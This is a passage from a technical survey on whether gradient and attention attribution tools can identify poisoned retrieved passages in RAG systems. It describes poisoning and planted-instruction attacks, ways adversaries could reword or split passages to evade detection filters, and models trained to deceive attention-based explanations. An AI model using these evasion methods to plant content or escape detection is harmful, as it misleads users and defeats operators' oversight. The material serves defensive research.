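Someone who writes a retrieved passage can change the model's input but not its weights. Wang and colleagues had in mind a company that hides its model's biases from an auditor, and they considered attacks on the input unrealistic in many such settings. Their result would apply directly only if the attacker controlled the weights used to compute the scores, for example because the operator had downloaded a surrogate model from an untrustworthy source.

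### Smoothing the tool or flattening the model

If curvature is the problem, one remedy is to reduce it. Dombrowski and colleagues left the model alone and changed only the calculation of the attribution, where they replaced ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

softplus(*x*) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(β*x*))

When *x* goes from −0.01 to 0.01, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of softplus with β = 1 rises only from 0.4975 to 0.5025. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the limit on how much the map can change shrinks in proportion to β, and in their experiments a value around 1 recovered the original maps. The smoothed tool was substantially harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed one even when the adversary attacked it directly, though it was not immune. Smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. SmoothGrad, an older method that adds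 random noise to the input and averages the resulting gradients, gave similar protection but typically needs 10 to 50 passes.

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, object that the softplus calculation explains a different network from the one that produced the answer. This objection is serious for an investigator, who needs to know what the deployed model did. The method also doesn't transfer directly to current language models. Llama models, for example, already use a smooth function where older networks use ReLU, and their attention layers also add curvature.

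Rieger and Hansen prefer to average the maps from several attribution methods. The squared error of the average can't exceed the average of the methods' squared errors. On 100 images, an adversary who knew which methods were combined changed the combined map less than the individual maps. But the average can still be less accurate than the best single method, and it keeps any error that all the methods share. The three methods they combined all work backwards through the same network, so they may well share some errors.

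Another option is to train a flatter model. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares three ways to do this: penalising large weights, building the network with softplus, and penalising the size of the Hessian directly. Each made the attribution maps harder to manipulate, and they worked best together. But an operator who rents a closed model can't train it this way, and few operators would retrain a large open one to get better gradient scores.

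Limiting the overall change in a map may not be enough anyway, because a tool for finding poisoned passages reports only the top few. In an image example from Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ranking Explanations*, a map that moved a distance of 0.10 kept 92% of its top 50 pixels, while a map that moved only 0.07 kept 36%. Their training method, R2ET, therefore tries to widen the gap between the scores of the top features and the rest as well as reduce the curvature. They describe the theory behind it most fully in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022). Suppose feature *i* currently outscores feature *j* by *h*, and the adversary can change the input by at most ε. Then, they argue,

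average gap ≥ *h* − (ε/2) × ‖*H_i* − *H_j*‖

where *H_i* describes how quickly feature *i*'s score changes with the input.

Despite the word "provable", R2ET does not certify that the top passage will stay on top. Its bound covers the average gap along the path from the original input to the altered one, but the ranking that matters is the one at the end. If *h* is 4, ε is 1 and the last term is 6, the average gap is at least 1. Yet a gap that falls steadily from 4 to −2 also averages 1, and by the end feature *j* is on top. The bound uses the curvature at the original input only, so it can fail if the surface bends more sharply nearby. Chen and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how many steps an attack needs, but a defender would want a lower limit. R2ET did make rankings more stable in their experiments, which used tables, images and brain networks.

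Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, offer a more modest guarantee, and theirs works with any attribution tool. Their method, MeTFA, adds random noise to the input several times, recomputes the scores each time and reports a confidence interval for each feature's median score. A random score is equally likely to fall above or below the median, so the interval can be found by counting. With ten noisy runs, which require ten attributions instead of one, the range from the second-lowest score to the second-highest contains the median about 98% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution.

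Gan and colleagues report that MeTFA also helps against adversaries who know about the defence. But its guarantee covers the noise that the user chose, not the worst change an adversary could find. It also covers only the stability of the score, and a stable score can be wrong. If an adversary found a wording that scored low and whose close variants also scored low, MeTFA would report a narrow interval around a misleading number.

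### Is the tool at fault, or the network?

Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network for their results, which they say don't show that the attribution methods are broken. A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one particular input. After the input is changed, the network's sensitivities really are different, and the new map shows them correctly.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) build a fuller argument on this in *Rethinking Robustness*. The usual robustness metrics assume that a good tool should give similar explanations for images that look alike, but the model may not treat those images alike. In one of their tests, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made a network mislabel about half of the altered copies of an image, and slightly more noise raised that to 85%. Even when the label stays the same, its score may change considerably. The metrics therefore penalize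 a tool for correctly reflecting changes in the model's behavior.

Kiourti and colleagues therefore count two images as similar only if the images are close and the model gives the predicted label a similar score on both. They then measure how much each tool's attribution changes, on average, across similar images. To test the metric, they trained a good and a bad network on each of three image datasets. On one dataset, the networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. An older metric ranked integrated gradients as the least robust tool on the good network and the fourth most robust on the bad one, while the new metric ranked the tools in the same order on both.

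A metric that measures only the tool should rank tools in a consistent order across networks, but a consistent order doesn't prove that this metric does so. As defined, it doesn't adjust for the overall size of a tool's scores, so a tool with small scores could look robust on any network.

The argument is also weaker against Dombrowski and colleagues, who kept the entire output almost constant. Their altered images would probably count as similar under the new definition, yet the maps still changed completely. Kiourti and colleagues also average over similar inputs, while an adversary can pick the worst one. Whether the fault lies in the tool or the network makes little difference to someone looking for a poisoned passage, since the score is misleading either way.

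The most useful finding here from Kiourti and colleagues is that smoothing can come with lower faithfulness. They tested each tool's faithfulness by removing sets of pixels and comparing the change in output with the scores of those pixels. SmoothGrad was the second most robust tool but the least faithful, while integrated gradients was among the less robust and more faithful ones. They only raise the possibility of a general trade-off, but it is easy to see how one could arise, since a tool that gave every passage the same score would be impossible to manipulate but useless.

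### From pictures to passages

All the input attacks described so far change the attribution map but not the model's answer, so a dog is still classified as a dog. In the bridge example, the adversary has to change the answer from "1932" to "1937" and also hide the passage that changed it. The function 0.80 + 100*ab* shows the difference. In the top and bottom rows of its table, setting either number to zero leaves the output at 0.80, so neither passage had any influence on its own. The credit moved from one passage to the other, but the attack didn't have to hide a real cause.

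Still, the adversary could first write a version of passage 7 that makes the model answer "1937", then reword it to lower its attribution score without changing the answer. The second step looks much like the image attacks, since the output is fixed and only the attribution map has to change. It is harder because passage 7 must keep its large influence and the adversary controls only one passage out of ten, while the image attackers controlled every pixel.

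Large influence and a small gradient can certainly coexist. Suppose the model's internal score for "1937" is

S(*a*) + 0.2*b*, where S(*a*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*))

and that passage 7 raises *a* from −6 to 6 while another passage raises *b* from 0 to 1. Removing passage 7 lowers the score by 0.995, and removing the other passage lowers it by 0.2. But S is almost flat at *a* = 6, where its slope is about 0.0025. The slope in *b* is 0.2. A plain gradient therefore ranks the other passage about eighty times higher than the one that mattered most. Integrated gradients would get this case right if its blank input put *a* at −6 and *b* at 0, because it follows *a* all the way up the curve.

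An adversary would have to cause something like this deliberately, in a real model, by choosing words. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) describes the closest experiment with images, in which the adversary could alter only a small patch. It could change the label and keep most of the heat map off the patch, but it got the intended label about 78% of the time, compared with nearly 100% when it didn't try to hide the patch.

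A further difficulty is that text can't change by tiny amounts as a pixel can. The smallest change replaces one token with another, and the two tokens' vectors may be far apart. The approximation *H*δ holds for small steps, so it is of little use for a step that large, and guarantees that assume small changes don't cover it either. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested restricting inputs to a fixed set of values as a possible defence, and text is already restricted in this way.

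Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't seem to be much of a defence. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) replaced a few words per text with near-synonyms from a list, keeping only replacements that left the predicted category unchanged. They could query the classifier and see its attribution scores, but they didn't use its weights. They tested five collections of texts and six types of model, including BERT, and report that every model and attribution method was vulnerable. In one news item about an American military base, "location" became "places", "Romania" became "Rumania" and "Rumsfeld" became "Clinton". The classifier's confidence that this was world news fell from 0.99 to 0.97, but the correlation between the old and new word scores from integrated gradients was −0.07.

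The changes were more noticeable than Ivankay and colleagues say, since "Clinton" is not a synonym for "Rumsfeld". That wouldn't matter to an adversary who plants a passage, because nobody has an original version to compare it with. The adversary can choose any wording that the system will retrieve and the model will treat as true. Compared with the image attackers, they have to make coarser changes but have far more options to search.

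An attacker may not need to know which attribution tool the operator uses. Ivankay and colleagues found that their altered texts also worked against models and attribution methods they had not targeted. But Rieger and Hansen found that, for images, an attack on one method had much less effect on another. Nobody has established which pattern holds for retrieved passages, so it is unclear whether operators can protect themselves by keeping their choice of tool secret.

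The attacker also controlled the whole text in these experiments, and only had to move credit from one word to another within it. If the word "1937" loses credit to a full stop in the same passage, the passage's total may not change. An adversary trying to hide passage 7 needs to move credit out of that passage altogether. None of these studies measured that, so they don't show how often a poisoned passage could escape a gradient tool.

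The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that a low gradient score is no reason to clear a passage. A high score is only weak evidence that a passage drove the answer, because someone who can manipulate the gradients may be able to give a harmless passage a high score. Wang and colleagues point out that misleading gradients don't affect tools that look only at a model's inputs and outputs, though they expect such tools to have other weaknesses. An operator could still use gradients to screen passages quickly, then check each suspect by removing it and seeing whether the answer changes, but this would miss any poisoned passage that scored too low in the screening.

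## The case against attention weights

Wang and colleagues found poisoned passages far more often with attention scores than with gradient scores. But a method can find planted text without measuring its influence on the answer, and researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention measures influence at all. If it doesn't, a passage could drive the answer while receiving little attention.

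The debate began with text classifiers much smaller than today's language models. In a typical classifier, an encoder first gave each word a vector, usually with a recurrent network, which passes information along the text from word to word. A single attention layer then gave each vector a weight and added up the weighted vectors. A final layer turned the total into a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive. Because there was only one set of weights, researchers could change them by hand and see the effect on the prediction.

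### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They found that neither held consistently.

The first test used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, the attention ranking of words had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. On posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation with gradients was only about 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed much more with each other than with attention.

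In the second test, they changed only the model's attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had held a large share of the weight. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model gave a high weight to "waste". The search found weights that favoured "was" instead, and the model's output was 0.01 with both sets of weights.

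One exception was hospital records showing that a patient had diabetes. A few words in the record were usually enough to establish the diagnosis, and changing the attention weights did change the prediction. A poisoned passage may be closer to this case than to a film review, because it is often the only text that supports the false answer.

Jain and Wallace also admit that many irrelevant words could lower the correlations artificially, and that gradients and leave-one-out scores are no gold standard.

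### Erasing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They asked only whether the weights show which vectors matter to the attention layer's own output, and ignored what the encoder had done before. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted category changed.

Their main models attended to whole sentences at this stage. In 8% to 12% of cases across four collections of texts, erasing the most attended sentence changed the category but erasing a random sentence did not. The reverse was much rarer, so the weights carried some information. But in at least 84% of cases, neither erasure changed the category.

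That alone doesn't prove the weights wrong, since several sentences may each be enough to show that a post is about sport. Serrano and Smith therefore also erased items one at a time from the top of a ranking until the predicted category changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared the attention ranking with a gradient ranking, which orders items by how fast the output changes as each attention weight changes. For every model with an encoder, the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures outnumbered those on which the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

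This need not contradict the poisoning tests, where gradients did far worse than attention, because the gradients measured different things. Serrano and Smith took them with respect to the attention weights, while the passage tools take them with respect to the input tokens and add up their sizes.

### What counts as an explanation

In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. The parts of a model that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest of it, so weights that a researcher inserts by hand may be ones that no trained model would produce. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the original one false. The average IMDb review in the data has 179 words, and there are many ways to combine 179 numbers into the same total.

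They proposed four checks. One was to make all the weights equal. On a set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.964 to 0.960. The classifier hardly needed attention there, so it proves little that shuffling the weights barely changed its output. Another check was to train eight models from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary without an adversary. On some of the diabetes records, they varied so much that the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace looked less remarkable.

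A third check transferred the weights to a simpler model that looks at each word separately and has no information about its neighbours. If the weights reflect the importance of words, they should help this model too. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained an adversary, a complete model that learned to match the original's predictions while keeping its weights as different as possible, and tested its weights in the same way. These are the simple model's F1 scores:

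| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on three tasks and nearly tied for first on the fourth. The adversary's weights were less useful than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. So ordinary attention weights contain information about which words matter.

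However, the adversary scored as well as the original model on IMDb, even though its weights differed from the original's by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their result should worry anyone who looks to attention for a single faithful explanation. An investigator looking for a poisoned passage needs a faithful explanation, so their reply supports using attention as a clue but not as a measurement of influence.

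### Low attention to words the model needs

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide their reliance on chosen words. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention on the chosen words)

The penalty is zero when the chosen words get no attention and grows without limit as their total share of attention approaches 100%. λ sets the penalty's weight.

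In one task, the model had to identify a person's gender from a biography that the researchers had labelled by its pronouns alone. A recurrent model normally put 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns and was always right. After training with the penalty, it put less than a millionth of one percent there and was still always right. When the researchers hid the pronouns, the same kind of model was right only 63.3% of the time, so the model trained with the penalty was plainly still using them.

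The deception sometimes reduced accuracy. In another task, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to each film review and penalised attention to the review. The recurrent model's attention to the review fell from 77.7% to 0.04%, but its accuracy also fell, from 76.9% to 60.6%. Hiding reliance on a few words was apparently easier than hiding reliance on nearly half the text.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the models did this. Recurrent models moved the information into the vectors of neighbouring words, which could then receive the attention. When the design prevented this, the models made the vectors of the hidden words longer, so a tiny weight was enough to pass on their information.

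All of this required control of training, which someone who writes a retrieved passage doesn't have. But the experiment proves that a model can rely heavily on text that gets a low attention weight, and both mechanisms have counterparts in language models that nobody trained to deceive.

### Large weights on nearly empty tokens

What a token contributes through an attention head depends on its weight and on the vector that the weight multiplies:

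contribution of token *j* = α_j × **v**_j

Suppose one token has an attention weight of 0.80 and a vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 4. Their contributions have lengths of 0.08 and 0.20, so the second token contributes 2.5 times as much as the first, with a sixteenth of the attention.

Language models routinely give a large share of their attention to tokens that have little meaning. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) called these tokens "attention sinks". The sink is usually the first token of the text. In passages of 4,096 tokens, the first token often received more than half of the last token's attention in every layer except the lowest two. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report a share of almost 80% for a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open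 model.

A common explanation, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), is that attention weights must add up to 1. Even when no token is relevant to a head, its attention has to go somewhere, and it affects the head's output least when it goes to a token with a short vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with one head in Gemma 7B, which attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise the head attends to the first token, whose vector is the shortest, and so changes almost nothing.

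A sink on the first token doesn't necessarily distort a ranking of passages, because that token normally belongs to the operator's instructions and takes attention away from all the passages. Sinks inside the passages are more troublesome, since a passage could score highly because one of its full stops became a sink. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) found sinks on full stops, colons and line breaks at various points in a text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) studied 11 model families and found further sinks that arise mainly in the middle layers, where they draw less attention than the first token but still a significant amount.

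Researchers disagree about what to do with such tokens. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recommends filtering out punctuation before any analysis of attention. But this would remove many of the tokens that AttnTrace relies on, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that sinks carry global information that affects the output. If so, filtering would discard real evidence. The attention weight alone can't show whether a given full stop summarizes information or just absorbs excess attention.

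One correction is to multiply each weight by the length of its vector. This deals with short vectors but requires access to more of the model's internals. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, lists the correction among the improvements that followed the 2019 debate.

How much sinks matter also depends on the model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined ten models that read both images and text. In seven of them, sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image, while in the other three they received at most 12%. The language model inside each system largely determined which group it was in. An attention tool tuned on one model may therefore need retuning for another.

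### Information that has already moved

Language models normally move information to neighbouring words, as the deceptive models did. After the first layer, a token's vector describes more than its own word, and after twenty layers it may contain information from throughout the preceding text.

Suppose that in an early layer the word "opened" in the user's question gives passage 7 a weight of 0.40. In a later layer, the token that will produce "1937" gives "opened" a weight of 0.50 and passage 7 only 0.05. The route from passage 7 through the question then has a strength of 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the direct route. A tool that adds up the attention from the answer to each passage misses the route through the question. Information can also pass through other passages. A token can only attend to tokens that come before it, so passage 8 may carry information from passage 7,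 but not the other way round.

Barbero and colleagues prove a bound that counts all these routes:

effect of an early token on a later one ≤ constant × sum over all routes of the product of the weights along the route

The number of routes grows very quickly with the number of layers. The bound also gives only an upper limit on the effect, and it treats the weights as fixed, although changing a passage changes them.

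The older classifiers show how much mixing can matter. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with one that handles each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith had to erase far fewer items to change a prediction when the model had no encoder, and attention then did about as well as gradients or better. Much of the trouble found in 2019 apparently came from treating weights on mixed vectors as weights on the original words.

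This mixing is less serious for a tool that scores passages than for one that scores words. If information moves from "1937" to the full stop at the end of the same sentence, the passage still gets the credit. An error occurs only when information moves into the question or another passage. Attention sinks also limit the mixing. Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the special first token, which serves as the sink. They therefore think sinks help deep models keep tokens distinct. Although sinks distort attention scores, they also keep some information where a tool would look for it.

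### Why flatter models can have less stable attention

Gradient maps become steadier when training reduces the model's curvature. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) asked whether attention does too.

They reduced curvature with little extra computation by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of training steps. A model that takes large steps can't settle in a narrow, sharply curved valley because it keeps overshooting. Under idealised conditions, the total curvature with respect to the model's weights is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. For one network, they raised η from 0.005 to 0.5, which lowers this limit from 400 to 4. They argue that lowering curvature with respect to the weights also tends to lower curvature with respect to the input, which is the kind that affects gradient maps.

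Their measure of sensitivity is the largest change an adversary can cause in a map by slightly altering the image, after scaling both maps to length 1. It runs from 0 to about 2. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that doesn't use attention, the higher learning rate cut the sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.61 to 0.10, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. Penalising curvature directly gave similar results but took about four times as long. For a vision transformer, which applies attention to patches of an image, gradient sensitivity fell from 0.11 to 0.07.

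Attention maps behaved differently, and Mehrpanah and colleagues explain this with entropy, a measure of how evenly a head spreads its attention:

entropy = −Σ α_j log α_j

With four tokens, entropy ranges from 0, when one token gets all the weight, to log 4 (about 1.39), when all four get equal weight. The last column below gives the distance between the old and new weights if an altered input moves the largest weight to a different token.

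| Weights on four tokens | Entropy | Distance if the peak moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |

Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the largest possible change in a layer's attention weights shrinks as the layer's minimum entropy rises. If the entropy can never fall below 1.33, every pattern the layer can produce is close to uniform, so no input can change the weights much. A layer with a low minimum can produce sharply peaked attention, which makes large changes possible, but an adversary may not be able to find them.

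Curvature doesn't appear in this limit. Worse, a higher learning rate tends to enlarge the matrices that produce the attention weights, which lowers the minimum entropy. Raising the learning rate can therefore make attention easier to move, even as it steadies gradients.

To test whether the requirement that weights add up to 1 was responsible, they replaced the standard softmax formula with kernel attention, which passes the queries and keys through a simple function, multiplies them and leaves out the rescaling. They then trained vision transformers with each kind of attention on a small set of photographs and measured the sensitivity of five attention scores:

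| Attention score | Softmax, ordinary training | Softmax, high learning rate | Kernel, ordinary training | Kernel, high learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average of all layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

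Rollout and flow are meant to account for indirect routes by following attention from layer to layer. The high learning rate made both much less stable with softmax. With kernel attention, it improved three of the five scores, left one unchanged and made one worse. The improvement also depended on the GELU function, and similar functions did not produce it.

Kernel attention is a poor remedy. Even after the improvement, most of its scores were more sensitive than those of the ordinary softmax model. That comparison needs some caution because the models may differ in size. The caption gives the same size for both, but a label in the table gives a smaller one for softmax. Kernel attention also requires training from scratch, so an operator can't convert an existing model.

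The results on smaller images were mixed too. On one set, the high learning rate made all five softmax scores slightly worse. On another, it reduced the final layer's sensitivity from 0.91 to almost nothing, the opposite of what the theory suggests. Mehrpanah and colleagues' claim that gains "often" fail to transfer to attention is fair, but a stronger claim would not be justified.

All the models were image classifiers, and the adversary could alter the whole image. The theory assumes a fixed number of tokens, while retrieved text varies in length. The attack also barely penalized changes to the model's output, so some of the changes in the maps may reflect real changes in what the model computed. The findings give reason to doubt that flatter training would protect a tool that uses attention to attribute answers to passages, but they don't measure how easily someone could fool such a tool.

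No choice of training can make attention weights both hard to manipulate and useful for attribution. Nearly uniform attention is hard to manipulate, but it gives every passage almost the same score. A tool can single out a passage only when attention has peaks, and an adversary can move those peaks.

### Attention as a proxy

People who build tools on attention can accept most of this criticism. Choudhary and colleagues, for instance, offer the weights behind their Attention-Variance Filter only as a proxy. On this view, a security tool can meet a lower standard than the one debated in 2019. The proxy only has to rank the poisoned passage above the others, and researchers can test that directly.

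Wang and colleagues report good results for AttnTrace across 15 kinds of attack. They also tested it on a real problem. A Nikkei investigation found that researchers at 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers asking AI reviewers for praise, and AttnTrace could locate instructions of this kind. Wang and colleagues add that removal tests are also noisy, because the probability of an answer depends on things like context length, which changes whenever someone removes a passage.

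For ordinary poisoned passages, these results are better evidence than the 2019 experiments, because they concern whole passages in current language models. The theoretical objections matter more when an adversary has a reason to separate attention from influence. Even that adversary is constrained, because attention is the only mechanism that moves information between tokens, as Barbero and colleagues point out. A passage that received no attention from any later token, in any layer, could not affect the answer. But a passage that received only a little could still affect it, either because its vectors are long or because the question's tokens carry its information to the answer, so an operator can't safely clear a passage just because its attention score is low.

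## The case that a successful attack leaves a trace

In practice, an adversary may find it hard to keep a passage's attention score low while still changing the answer. Choudhary and colleagues argue that these aims conflict, because a passage stands out more as the attack becomes more effective. If the model answers "1937" in the bridge example, passage 7 has outweighed the nine honest passages together. It must therefore have affected the model more than any one of them did, and an effect that large should be visible somewhere.

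The argument has three premises. First, if a minority of passages changes the answer, those passages must have unusually large influence. Second, that influence must appear in something the operator can measure, which for Choudhary and colleagues is attention. Third, legitimate passages must receive fairly even attention, because otherwise they would look suspicious too. Choudhary and colleagues call the conflict between success and stealth fundamental, but they support this claim with experiments rather than a proof.

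### The distinguishing game

To define what it would mean for an attack to leave no trace, they use a game of the kind that cryptographers use to define secure encryption. An adversary plays against a defender, with an arbiter in between:

1. The arbiter picks a question and a wrong answer, and retrieves a clean set of passages.
2. The adversary, who knows the whole system and the collection, writes a limited number of poisoned passages. The arbiter adds them to the collection and retrieves a second set, which contains them.
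3. The arbiter gives the defender the question and both sets, in random order.
4. The defender says which set is corrupted.

The defender's advantage measures how far the result is from guessing:

advantage = |probability that the defender wins − ½|

An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power has an advantage above τ. A perfectly stealthy attack has a τ of zero.

The game is easier than an operator's task because the defender sees the clean set next to the corrupted one and only has to pick the more unusual of the two. An operator sees a single set and needs a threshold for deciding whether it is unusual enough to act on.

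### From attention weights to a filter

The defender that Choudhary and colleagues built starts from attention weights averaged over all layers and heads. For each passage, it adds up the weights that the answer's tokens gave to the passage's α most attended tokens, where α is 5, 10 or all of them. A small α stops a long passage from scoring highly just because it has many tokens. The defender then turns the totals into percentages:

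share of passage *i* = 100 × (total for passage *i*) / (sum of the totals for all passages)

They call this share the normalised passage attention score. If *k* passages share attention evenly, each gets 100/*k* percent. The variance measures how far a set is from that:

variance = (1/*k*) × sum over passages of (share − 100/*k*)²

In the game, the defender names the set with the higher variance. For a single set, Choudhary and colleagues use the Attention-Variance Filter, which works as follows:

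1. Reorder the passages by attention score. Models tend to give slightly more attention to text near the end of the prompt, and reordering reduces this effect.
2. Compute the shares and their variance.
3. If the variance is at or below the threshold, stop.
4. Otherwise remove the passage with the largest share and go back to step 2, unless the filter has already removed as many passages as the operator thinks an adversary could have planted.

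In the main tests this limit was one passage in ten, which matched the number planted. Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold at 26.2 by computing the variance for clean sets on one question set with Llama 2 and adding one standard deviation to the mean. They used the same threshold for every other model and question set.

For the ten passages about the bridge, the arithmetic looks like this:

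| Shares of attention | Variance | Filter's action |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 10% | 0 | Keeps all |
| Passage 7 at 24%, the others equal | 22 | Keeps all |
| Passage 7 at 40%, the others equal | 100 | Removes passage 7 |
| Passages 2 and 7 at 19% each, the others equal | 20 | Keeps all |

When one passage receives *s*% of the attention and the other nine split the rest equally, the variance is (*s* − 10)²/9. One passage can therefore receive about 25% of the attention, roughly three times as much as each of the others, and still pass.

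### Results against ordinary attacks

Choudhary and colleagues tested the filter on five models and four question sets, with 100 questions from each set. The attacks in these tests made no attempt to avoid attention. (Adversaries who did optimise against the filter succeeded up to 35% of the time.)

The game was played with four open models and three question sets, using only attacks that had changed the answer. The defender picked the corrupted set 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28 over chance. The rate ranged from 41% to 99%, and was below 50% in three of the 72 combinations of model, question set, attack and α. Some of the low rates are based on few cases because the attack rarely succeeded in those combinations. In a separate test on Mistral-7B and Llama 2, the filter removed the poisoned passage in 86% of successful attacks.

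The next table gives attack success rates on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, with passages from Google Search. The ranges cover the three choices of α.

| Model | Planted instruction, no filter | With filter | False statement, no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 88.2% | 1.6–5.0% | 17.2% | 6.6–8.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.6% | 2.4–2.8% | 23.4% | 7.4–8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 14.0% | 2.6–3.0% | 29.4% | 6.2–7.2% |
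| GPT-4o | 33.4% | 4.8–7.0% | 26.6% | 9.2–11.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 49.6% | 10.3–25.6% | 17.0% | 8.6–20.3% |

The fall from 88.2% to 1.6% is the largest in the paper. The filter was weakest on DeepSeek-R1, where false statements succeeded more often with the filter than without it in one setting. Choudhary and colleagues don't explain why, but one possible reason is that DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the filter also counts attention from many tokens that aren't part of the final answer. They say that α should grow with the length of the answer, and on this model the filter did best when it counted all tokens.

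The CorruptRAG attack, which presents the false answer as an update to outdated information, was also harder to stop. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 2, the filter with α = 5 lowered its success rate only from 51.8% to 39.8%.

Choudhary and colleagues report that the filter reduced average attack success to 6.6%, 6.0% and 4.8% on their three main question sets. These averages are slightly optimistic because they use the best α for each model and attack, whereas an operator has to choose α in advance. Averaging over all three choices of α gives 7.9%, 7.7% and 6.9%, which is still a large improvement.

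Without an attack, the filter lowered accuracy by an average of 4 to 6 percentage points. The main competing method was Certified Robust RAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. The keyword version of that method allowed fewer successful attacks than the filter in 23 of 30 comparisons, but gave fewer correct answers under attack in 17 of them.

### A decisive passage with little influence

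The first premise is at its strongest when honest passages agree and poisoned ones are a minority, as Choudhary and colleagues assume.

If honest passages disagree, or the model is unsure for some other reason, a passage may change the answer without having much influence on its probability, because the model gives whichever answer is most probable. Suppose that without passage 7 the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.52 and "1937" a probability of 0.46. Passage 7 raises "1937" to 0.50 and lowers "1932" to 0.48. The answer changes, but the influence of passage 7 is only log(0.50/0.46), or about 0.08, compared with 3.7 in the earlier example, where it raised the probability of "1937" from 0.02 to 0.80.

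Experiments by Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, suggest that common attacks rely on a single powerful passage. They gave Llama-3-8B five passages per question, including one from the PoisonedRAG attack, and its answer contained the attacker's target for 60 of 100 HotpotQA questions. In 57 of those 60 cases, the model also gave the target when the poisoned passage was the only one in its context.

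They also tried to build attacks that worked only alongside honest evidence. Only seven of 311 attempts produced an answer that needed both the poisoned passage and the honest one, and a larger model produced none. Such an attack could be harder for the filter to catch because it could split the attention between passages. If passages 2 and 7 each drew 19% of the attention, the variance would be 20, compared with 87 if a single passage drew the same 38%.

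Some attacks that researchers count as successful involve no influence from the poisoned passage. In 14 of Dahal and Xiong's 60 cases, the model had already given the target answer with clean passages. An answer can also mention a false claim in order to reject it, and an automated judge found that only 35 of the 60 answers clearly endorsed the target. Choudhary and colleagues also count an attack as successful when the answer contains the target, so some of the filter's apparent misses may be cases in which the poisoned passage changed nothing and there was no large influence to detect.

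### Whether attention follows influence or wording

Choudhary and colleagues show that poisoned passages tend to draw attention, but a passage could do so because of its wording or its influence on the answer.

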